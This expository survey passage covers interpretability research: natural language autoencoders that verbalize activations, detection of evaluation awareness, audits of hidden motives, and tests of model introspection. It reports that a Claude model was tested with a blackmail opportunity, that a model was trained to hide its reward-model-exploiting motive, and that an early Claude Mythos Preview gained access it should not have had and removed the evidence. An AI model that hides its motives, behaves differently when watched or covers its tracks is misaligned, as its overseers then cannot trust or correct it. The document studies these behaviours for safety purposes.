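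The explanations also helped researchers find the cause of a fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the explanations well before the model began to use it, often before the question contained any real clue to it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

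*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) offers strong evidence that the verbalizer does more than work out what the nearby text says and add plausible guesses. The study used versions of four open models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Several versions of the same model, each with a different secret, read exactly the same text. The explanations named a version's own secret at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another version's secret at no more than 2.8 percent. The verbalizers had trained only on the original models, so they couldn't have learned the secrets in training.

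Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the explanations also follow arithmetic on activations. They added and subtracted the activations for three words of an analogy, such as king − man + woman. If activations combine as meanings do, the explanation of the result should mention "queen". With activations taken at the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 percent of explanations named the right word, and hardly any named the subtracted one. Explanations that mentioned neither of the two added words were right even more often (91 to 95 percent), so the verbalizer wasn't just naming a word related to one of the inputs.

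These results show that a word in an explanation can depend on something specific in the activation, but not that the sentences around it are true.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may make it behave better than it otherwise would. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it a chance to blackmail him. It declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the explanations described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

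To measure this more broadly, the researchers took explanations from 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any of them referred to an evaluation. A language model graded the explanations and agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 explanations. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. More than 5 percent of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

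Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that should make suspicion more or less likely. They steered the model toward or away from evaluation awareness with a vector obtained by comparing prompts that did and didn't mention a test, and the measure rose and fell as expected. When they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets of tests.

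The measure is only useful for comparisons. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of responses that openly mentioned a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Even tokens right next to an open mention had explanations that didn't refer to it.

Explaining every token would take a lot of compute, since each explanation is over a hundred tokens long. Torrielli and colleagues found that auditors need to explain far fewer tokens if they choose them well. On three of four datasets, explaining 5 percent of the tokens achieved 95.8 percent of the success rate of explaining all of them.

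### An audit with a known answer

An audit tests the method better when someone has planted the fault. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and to hide this motive. Reward models are programs that score answers in training. The model had learned their supposed preferences from made-up documents about an Oxford study, so it did things like add chocolate to recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate this model with various tools. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models.

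The agent could find this root cause using only the explanations and conversations with the model, without the training data that earlier successful audits had relied on. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits an activation into components that researchers then have to label. It revealed separate components for things like chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

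The explanations weren't useful in every setup. When the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, it quickly found the documents about the study, and the explanations added nothing. They also didn't help the agent find noticeably more of the model's individual quirks. Another version of the verbalizer, trained on a later layer, produced explanations that included specific biases but not the general motive.

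The verbalizer in this audit had also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the made-up study. It could have added the study to its description of an activation that represented only chocolate. This objection doesn't apply to the secret-word experiment, because those verbalizers came from the unaltered models.

### Invented details

Many claims in an explanation are about the text the model was reading, so anyone can check them. One explanation claimed that a text about Korean history mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a set of royal records, but the text didn't mention it. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent about details.

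Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise people to look for recurring themes in the explanations and to treat single claims with suspicion.

In 2026, a group of researchers tested how much the explanations depend on Claude's summaries. They trained two pairs of networks for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm start. One pair started with ordinary summaries, and the other with false but related statements that Claude wrote about each text. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts. It counted a claim as plausible if the claim was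 true of the text, because nobody knows what would be true of the activation.

| Warm start | Variance explained after the warm start | Variance explained after full training | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The pair that began with falsehoods ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the ordinary pair, although 99.3 percent of its claims were still implausible. Training improved the ordinary pair's reconstructions but cut its share of plausible claims by nearly two thirds. Denamganaï cites the comparison as a real case in which a high reconstruction score accompanied explanations that readers can't take at face value.

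False claims can help with reconstruction if they vary with the text in a regular way. If texts about Latin American crafts tend to produce claims about Portuguese fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn that those claims usually indicate a text about Latin American crafts. Such claims are useful only to a receiver that knows this correspondence.

The final passage of each explanation, which describes the last few words of the text, also accounts for much of the score. Claude usually quoted those words correctly even when it had to lie about everything else. Earlier work found that removing the final passage ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two passages of a typical explanation has little effect. A pair trained only on final passages explained 67% of the variance. Much of the score may therefore come from information a reader could get by looking at the end of the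 text.

Two further experiments showed that training does remove some kinds of false material. In one, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence but dropped it completely within 100 rounds of the main training. In the other, Claude worked praise of Carthage into the body of the summaries. Only 9 percent of explanations still mentioned Carthage after 100 rounds, and 0.6 percent after 200. Explanations could be at most 150 tokens long, so the praise took up space that the verbalizer could use to tell one activation from another. Training thus removed material that didn't help the reconstructor, but left falsehoods that did.

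Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the researchers used only a fifth of the texts in Anthropic's setup for it. The explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 were far more plausible but explained less of the variance (0.61). That comparison involves different models and judges, but it is another sign that the reconstruction score is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Identifying a state and describing it

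Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that better training of this kind would not solve the problem, because reconstruction only tests whether the verbalizer's description identifies the activation, not whether it explains what the activation does in the model.

They imagine an explanation with two clauses: the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and its role is to make the model break bad news gently. The words in the first clause may be enough to find the activation. If so, deleting the second clause wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the estimate of the activation. Similarly, a witness can describe a suspect's shirt well enough for the police to find him without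 knowing what he did.

One objection is that true claims seem to help reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a single true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones. One would expect both results if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject, since true claims are usually the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about the model's own processing.

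They contrast reconstruction with a 2025 experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated an internal feature for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the feature's role, the answer would probably not have changed this way. But such experiments take a lot of work for every prompt, so a method that simply produces English is attractive.

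Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that a good reconstruction proves an explanation true. They use explanations to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means, and Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this. How far this answers the criticism depends on what each check can establish:

| Check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and steering | The activation influences the rhyme | How much of the plan it contains, since half the attempts failed |
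| Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" and steering | The activation influences the choice of number | Whether it is a belief about the reward, a copy of the instructions or a leaning toward even numbers |
| Making tests more or less obvious | Some state varies with how much a conversation resembles a test | Whether that state is a suspicion of being tested or a response to artificial wording |
| Finding the faulty training examples | The training data could have caused the switches of language | What happened inside the model in any one conversation |
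| Auditing a model with a planted motive | Explanations can reveal a hidden motive | How often they would reveal one that nobody had planted |

Steering comes closest to the Texas experiment, because it could have shown that the explanation was wrong. But it doesn't show which description is right when several predict the same change in behavior. Šekrst and Geld suggest that adding "even numbers are penalized" as a vector may have worked much like adding the sentence to the prompt.

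The critics' argument is hardest to answer in the cases that matter most to auditors. In a real model, nobody has planted the motive, and nobody can observe whether the model suspects a test. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access rights it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, but the transcript can confirm only that it happened, not why.

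Better experiments could narrow down the possibilities by separating suspicion of a test from artificial wording, which usually occur together. Researchers could compare well-disguised tests, which have natural wording, with real requests in artificial wording, such as an exam question that a student pastes into a chat. If the explanations mentioned an evaluation for the disguised tests but not for the student's question, that would support the description "suspects a test" over "notices artificial wording."

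Šekrst and Geld propose such checks for at least a sample of claims about what a state does. They would list these claims separately from the words that only identify the state, so readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports. They would also report how often the explanations are wrong about the text, and assume that claims about the model's processing are wrong at least as often. For a claim about a detail in Claude Opus 4.6's explanations, they would start from an error rate of about three in four.

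### How much a reader can learn

Several studies in the second half of 2026 measured how far an explanation's claims can be trusted. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from explanations for Qwen2.5-7B and changed each one to a false alternative. Only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A similar method recovered only 28 percent of the topics that the activations were known to contain. But the reconstruction held up under paraphrasing and got much worse when Dingeto masked the words that carry the content, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on the facts.

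The verbalizer may invent details because the activation doesn't contain them. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the gist, so a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed passages would have to guess names and numbers.

Denamganaï asked, more practically, whether someone reading an explanation can tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false ones, each with one or two claims altered. For example, one false account changed an adventure about shifting realities into one about time travel. Another language model then had to identify the true account using only the explanation. It stood in for a human reader, who would have taken far too long to judge every case.

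When the other accounts came from different conversations, the explanations were quite useful. With the explanations for Qwen, the judge scored 0.86 at finding the right account, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With altered versions of the same account, the score fell to 0.615. Even that overstates the value of the explanation, because the judge scored 0.563 when it read an explanation of a different conversation. Some of the altered accounts evidently looked wrong by themselves. The right explanation therefore closed only

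(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) = 12%

of the remaining distance to a perfect score. For Gemma, the figure was about 25 percent. A judge that read the conversation itself closed between 92 and nearly 100 percent of the distance, depending on whether the true account had been paraphrased.

An explanation usually shows which conversation an activation came from but is a poor guide to what was said in it. Šekrst and Geld draw a similar distinction, but they are mainly concerned with what a state does, while these explanations described only the conversation. They were the easy case because anyone with the transcript could have checked them.

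Denamganaï also tested a harder case. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcript shows a hint followed by the same letter in both cases, so telling them apart from the model's answers requires a run without the hint. A linear probe could find the difference in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges that read them closed no more than 8 percent of the distance to a perfect score.

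Explanations can also reveal things that a model fails to report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the learner's native language. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the explanations may add less for stronger models.

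### Rewarding true claims

If the reward ignores whether an explanation is true, an obvious remedy is to reward truth. Bazzani and Mossing added a language model judge that rewarded claims verifiably true of the text and penalized false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, since vague claims are hard to prove false. When they used it only in a short final phase of 50 rounds, the claims became substantially more accurate. Most of the verbalizer's other abilities didn't suffer, but it became less likely to detect a concept that the researchers had added to the model by steering.

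The verbalizer was also changed to receive activations from 28 layers and a weighted combination of earlier positions. Together, these changes improved most of the test results. Longer training alone didn't always help. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds, but explanations then became worse at revealing how the model had solved mathematics problems and when a book was written, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Information that is useful to an auditor may do little to improve the reconstruction, so it may be displaced by information that improves it more.

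In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, as in Denamganaï's, the question was whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. None of the changes improved the result on this test. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. But Denamganaï used a probe to find such information in a different model with different hints, so at least in that case the explanations left it out.

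Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead train a network to recover the original text from an activation. The network writes several versions, and training favors the ones that preserve the gist, the details, and the exact names and numbers. A separate model then answers questions using only the recovered text. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, it answered 62 percent of gist questions correctly, up from 45 percent with the best earlier method, and 62 percent of detail questions, up from 53 percent. The comparison didn't include natural language autoencoders. In more than a third of the outputs from the network's best version, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

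Both remedies improve claims about the text, because the judge can read the text but not the model's internal state. It can reward "this passage is about Korean history" when that is true, but it can't check "the model is trying to avoid detection". The vault with the diamond posed the same problem. Claims about the state will become more accurate only if accuracy carries over from claims about the text, and none of these studies tested that.

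Dingeto changes the model under study instead of the network that describes it. During training, small linear predictors have to read chosen facts from the activations, so the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. In the small networks built from templates, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, the verbalizers got 44 to 46 percent of the chosen facts right, up from almost none.

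More usefully, a newly trained probe could check the explanations, so readers with such a probe don't have to rely on the words alone. On the specially trained model, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on a model without that training. Dingeto then edited the explanations to make false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high. The probe still scored 0.95 on the specially trained model, while its score on the ordinary model fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing. But developers have to choose the facts in advance and supply the right answers during training. This is easy when the facts are the words in a text, and much harder when the question is whether the model suspects it is being tested.

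## Do a model's reports about itself track its internal states?

Asking a model about its internal states is much easier than training two extra networks to describe its activations, but the model's answer can be true for reasons unrelated to the state it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models. The description is correct, but the model learned to write it in training and did so without inspecting its own design.

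*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes two properties of self-reports. A report is faithful if it matches how the model behaves, and grounded if the process it describes caused the report. A report can depend on the right state and still be wrong, as when a model uses "sure" and "unsure" the wrong way round. To test for grounding, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes with it.

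### Adding a concept to the activations

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested this with a technique called concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey asked Claude to talk about bread, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the main experiment, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the bread vector to one layer's activations while Claude processed the question and wrote its answer.

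Claude Opus 4.1 both reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, at the best layer and strength. Opus 4 did about as well, and the older Claude models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. In one example, the vector came from text in capital letters, and Claude described an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It mentioned the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

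Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model reports 20 percent of the injections with no false alarms. Its "yes" is always correct, but after a "no" the chance of an injection is still 44 percent. The reports convey only about 0.11 bits per trial.

To test whether an injected vector simply makes "yes" more likely, Lindsey added the same vectors while Claude answered unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lindsey also tested whether Claude claimed to detect a thought because that gave it an excuse to write about the injected concept, such as bread. Claude still reported injections in 18 percent of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it had detected nothing. But when the prompt didn't mention injections and just asked whether anything was unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that Claude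 had recognized the concept.

These results support only Claude's detection and naming of the thought. Claude sometimes also called the thought "overly intense" or described an emotional reaction to it, but the experiment provides no way to check those details.

Lindsey also produced a false report that depended on an internal state. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked Claude whether it had meant to write it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to Claude's activations before the word appeared, Claude more often said it had meant to write the word, and made up a reason. Adding the vector after the word had no such effect. Claude's answer depended on its earlier activations, as a report of an intention should, but it was wrong because Claude hadn't chosen the word.

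### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Open models can do this too. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied a smaller model from the inside, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that also process images. In all these studies, models reported injections more often than they could name the concept:

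| Study and model | Reported an injection when there was one | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 1% to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 1% to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| *Did I See It or Think It?*, Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3% | 0% |

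Lederman and Mahowald found that 75 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the concept had been. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 percent. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, but they guessed common, concrete and pleasant things instead.

Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, the answer may not come from detecting the injection. A model with a bread vector in its activations is more likely to write "bread" whatever the topic. Lindsey discusses a similar case, in which a model starts to write "I am thinking about" and then an injected impulse makes it complete the sentence with "love". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the vector before Qwen began its answer, Qwen reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injections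 were in the later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while right ones often came later, in some settings after 43 words on average. In the image study, Qwen3-VL-8B named the concept less often when asked about its thoughts (3.3 percent) than when the vector was present but the question was about something else (8.7 percent). Only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts.

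If Qwen reports an injected thought about apples, the report is good evidence that a concept was injected, but the word "apples" is almost no evidence of which concept it was.

### Injected, or just unusual?

Even when Claude correctly reports an injected thought, it may be detecting only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude's activations were unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a model that wrote "I detect an injected thought" whenever anything was unusual would have had the same score.

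*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two cases by adding trials that left the activations alone but used a strange prompt, such as one telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they often reported an injection after these prompts too. When offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

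The models use one phrase for two states, an altered activation and an odd prompt, which signaling theory calls partial pooling. A reader who takes the phrase literally thinks only of the altered activation. The phrase still carries information, but "something is unusual" would be a better translation.

For Singh and colleagues, a correct report is also not enough for introspection in the strong sense. The model would have to represent its own state as a state, not just react to it. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a vector get too large. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything in that sense. It would be good enough for someone who only wants to know whether the activations have changed. The distinction matters more for questions nobody prepared for, since the rule would be useless for any other state.

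Some models may just be answering "yes" more often after an injection. In the small models tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), this bias explained the whole effect. Injections made "yes" more likely to the same degree whether the question was about the injection or about whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Lederman and Mahowald also found a bias in their much larger Qwen model, but it explained only part of the result. In one setting, an injection led the model to claim that it felt as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and to answer "yes" in 16 percent of trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these.

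Macar and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B that is more complicated than a push toward "yes". One group of internal components promotes the answer "no" by default, and other components respond to injected vectors by switching this group off. Different concepts activate different components, and for some pairs of concepts, adding either the difference between their vectors or its exact opposite led to a report. A single direction that favors "yes" couldn't produce both results. But the mechanism might also respond to odd prompts, so the finding doesn't resolve the objection from Singh and colleagues.

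### Where the reports come from

The ability to report injections appears late in training. Before its later training, Gemma claimed an injection in about 42 percent of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. Macar and colleagues also examined OLMo, an open model whose developers published a copy from every stage of training. OLMo still raised many false alarms after it had learned to imitate example dialogues. These nearly disappeared after the next stage, preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This improvement vanished when the researchers shuffled the labels marking which answer in each pair was better.

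Training can also suppress the reports. When Macar and colleagues edited Gemma's activations to remove the direction associated with refusing requests, detection of injected concepts rose from 11 to 64 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7 percent. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points without more false alarms, even for concepts that weren't used to train it. Vogel (2025), in *Small models can introspect, too*, found that simply asking a smaller Qwen model about injections didn't work, because its training had taught it to deny that it can introspect. A model can have the information and still answer "no" out of habit, which is a different obstacle from an incentive to misreport.

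Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability to report altered activations in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. Over more than 11,000 pairs of trials, the models' answers separated altered from unaltered activations with a score of 0.5007, where guessing scores 0.5. Linear probes on the activations, however, detected the difference with 96 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, but it tended to state lower confidence when Ferrara had altered its activations (a score of 0.647).

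Ferrara's models were smaller than most models that can report injections, and Ferrara altered other parts of the computation as well as adding vectors. Either difference might explain the result. Training can create the missing connection even in small models. In Ferrara's test, which used vectors absent from training, a model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights learned to name injected concepts, including some absent from its training. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may build a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general ability. That mechanism would still be useful to a developer who knows in advance which states matter.

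### Preferences a model learned from choices

In ordinary use, where researchers aren't adding vectors to a model's activations, users are more likely to want to know which factors the model gives weight to, for example when it recommends a hotel. In 2025, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues introduced a way to test models' reports about these factors, and Atkinson and colleagues, including Plunkett, have extended it.

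They trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had a random weight, from −100 to 100, for each of five attributes of some product. For example, Gregor Samsa might be choosing a washing machine by its noise, price and other attributes. The value of an option *x* is

U(*x*) = Σ *pᵢ* (*xᵢ* − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where *pᵢ* is the weight of attribute *i*, *xᵢ* is the option's score on it, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest possible scores. Suppose that only noise and capacity matter, with weights of −100 and 40. A machine 20 percent of the way up the noise range and 30 percent of the way up the capacity range is worth −20 + 12 = −8. A machine at 60 and 90 percent is worth −60 + 36 = −24, so the model should choose the quieter one. In training, the model saw only such pairs of options and the right choice, never the weights.

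In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between its answers and the weights they had worked out from its choices. Random weights mattered because a model might choose quiet hotels, and report that it values quiet, just because most people do. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that such common preferences explain why nearly all the models scored above chance even before training.

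They then followed one model, Qwen3-32B, through its training. Early on, its choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. Later, the correlation was 0.92 and faithfulness was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. A developer who tested only the model's choices would have seen a modest improvement and missed the much larger change in its reports.

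Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their faithfulness ended up below zero. They tended to report a positive weight where their choices showed a negative one, and the reverse. Believing these reports would be worse than believing random ones, though a reader who knew about the pattern could still learn something from them. The cause is unclear, but Qwen3-14B became much more faithful when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. When training could change only the later layers, its faithfulness was close to zero or negative. Preferences stored in later layers may come too late to be used by the mechanisms that put information into words.

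The reports concern lasting preferences, not a decision in progress. The model is asked how it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", but it has made no decision in that conversation. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues had already noted that such reports may draw on stored knowledge about the model instead of real-time monitoring. Stored knowledge is enough for a user who wants to know how the model usually chooses hotels, if the same knowledge drives the choices.

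### Comparing how a model chooses and how it reports

Atkinson and colleagues looked for signs of that inside the network. They took the early and late versions of Qwen3-32B and trained each to choose for one new character at a time, storing what it learned in a small set of added weights. This gave them 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but the one built on the late version had a faithfulness above 0.9, while the one built on the early version had a faithfulness below 0.3.

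For each model, the researchers gradually turned the added weights up from zero and estimated how much each part contributed to the output. They did this once while the model chose and once while it reported, which gave two lists of scores. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the weights that mattered most were in layer 38 for both tasks. In the unfaithful models, they were in layer 38 for reporting but in layer 49 for choosing.

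These scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested them by switching on only the parts that had mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the model's behavior on the other task came back. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount. This is evidence of grounding, since the report seems to use some of the same stored preferences as the choice. The test doesn't require anyone to read the report, so it might work on reports that people can't check.

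The similarity score can't yet show whether an individual model is faithful, because the scores of faithful and unfaithful models overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", one that gives the right weights by a separate route. Also, every faithful model was built on the late version and every unfaithful one on the early version, so longer training might explain some of the difference in similarity. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing characters within the early version. The model was slightly more faithful about characters with higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.2.

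### Emotion words

Researchers can check a model's statements about its preferences against its choices. For a word such as "afraid", they first have to decide what internal state the word could refer to. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found internal representations of emotion concepts. Each corresponds to a vector, so they could measure how active it was or add it to the model's activations.

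Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the emotion vectors activate when characters in a text display the corresponding emotion. They also track Claude's reaction as a situation described by a user becomes more dangerous. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" vector became active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply. Vectors for positive emotions correlated with Claude's preferences, and adding these vectors changed those preferences.

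The researchers call these states functional emotions. *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, by Hybrid Horizons, explains the term as behavior modeled on people influenced by an emotion and produced partly by abstract representations inside the model. Anthropic suggests that such mechanisms may result naturally from training a model to act like a character with human traits.

Using a human word for a model's state is justified to the extent that the state has the causes and effects people expect from the word. If a state becomes active as danger grows and makes cautious behavior more likely, someone who hears it called "fear" can predict quite well when it will occur and what the model will do. But people usually take "fear" to include a feeling, and evidence about causes and effects doesn't establish that the model has one or that the mechanism resembles the one in a brain. Luo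 Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about biological ones.

The "angry" vector can become active because a character in a story is angry, so its activity alone doesn't justify saying that Claude is angry. It is safer to say that Claude is processing the concept of anger. Saying that Claude is angry requires evidence that the vector is changing Claude's own behavior the way anger changes a person's.

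Claude's statement "I'm afraid" would be grounded if Claude became more likely to write it as the vector that tracks danger became more active. Adding the vector isn't a sufficient test, because that could make the word "afraid" more likely in any sentence, as in Lindsey's example with "love". With the vector added, researchers could ask the model both how it is reacting and how a calm character in a story feels. If only the answer about itself changed, that would be much better evidence that the statement is grounded.

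### Reports of experience

Nobody knows which internal state to measure to check a model's claims of conscious experience. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) studied when models make such claims. Without mentioning consciousness, they told seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to focus on their own focus and keep feeding output back into input. They then asked the models what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was.

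Gemini 2.0 Flash described an experience in 66 percent of trials, and the other six models did so in 96 to 100 percent. In three control conditions, the models first wrote about Roman history, first produced ideas about consciousness, or got only the final question. Six of the models claimed an experience in at most 2 percent of trials in these conditions. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, claimed one in 82 percent of trials after the history task, 22 percent after the consciousness task, and 100 percent when it got only the final question.

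Berg and colleagues tested whether the claims were role-play by adjusting components of Llama 3.3 70B that earlier work had labeled as related to deception and role-play. After giving the model the same instructions, they asked whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96 percent of trials with these components turned down and in 16 percent with them turned up. If the claims were role-play, turning the components down should have made them less common. The model was also more truthful on a test of common misconceptions with the components turned down, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.20 when they were turned up. Berg and colleagues suggest that the models may be role-playing when they deny experience.

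This is a problem for the simplest version of the role-play explanation, but other explanations remain. Developers train commercial models to deny being conscious, so turning the components down may just weaken the effect of that training. Berg and colleagues reply that turning them down hardly affected other content that models are trained to avoid, and produced no claims of experience in the control conditions. They accept that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case these components wouldn't detect it. The labels are also weak evidence of what the components do, because a component that is active in texts about deception may not control whether the model is honest about itself.

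*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) searched the training data for the origin of such statements. It followed two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through 66 stages of their early training, and OLMo 2 through its later training. The standard sentence in which a model denies being conscious was almost absent from the huge collections of general text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers had chosen. Training the models to imitate those dialogues made them write as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed the remaining claims of experience. Without the formatting that marks each speaker's turn, the models largely returned to their earlier behavior.

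Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence about a machine's inner states only if it refers to the machine that produced it and is connected to the state it reports. None of the models in the study produced statements that met both conditions. The same conditions apply to denials, so a model trained to say it isn't conscious provides no better evidence than one trained to say it is.

Training alone doesn't make a report ungrounded, since people also learn the word "toothache" from others. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, preference training, the same kind that suppressed claims of experience, made reports of injections more accurate. A report is grounded if it depends on the state after training. Researchers can test this for injections because they control the injected state. They don't have that control over experience, so Šekrst's second condition is much harder to meet, or even to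 test, for reports of experience.

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, agrees that models' affirmations and denials of experience need equal scrutiny but objects to dismissing both. People rely on models' statements about history and argue with their reasoning, yet dismiss their statements about experience without examining them. The usual justification is that models only repeat their training text, but they learned history from text too. Petruzella also argues that even a sincere denial doesn't prove that there is no experience, since people with depersonalization disorder feel like automatons although they clearly still have experiences.

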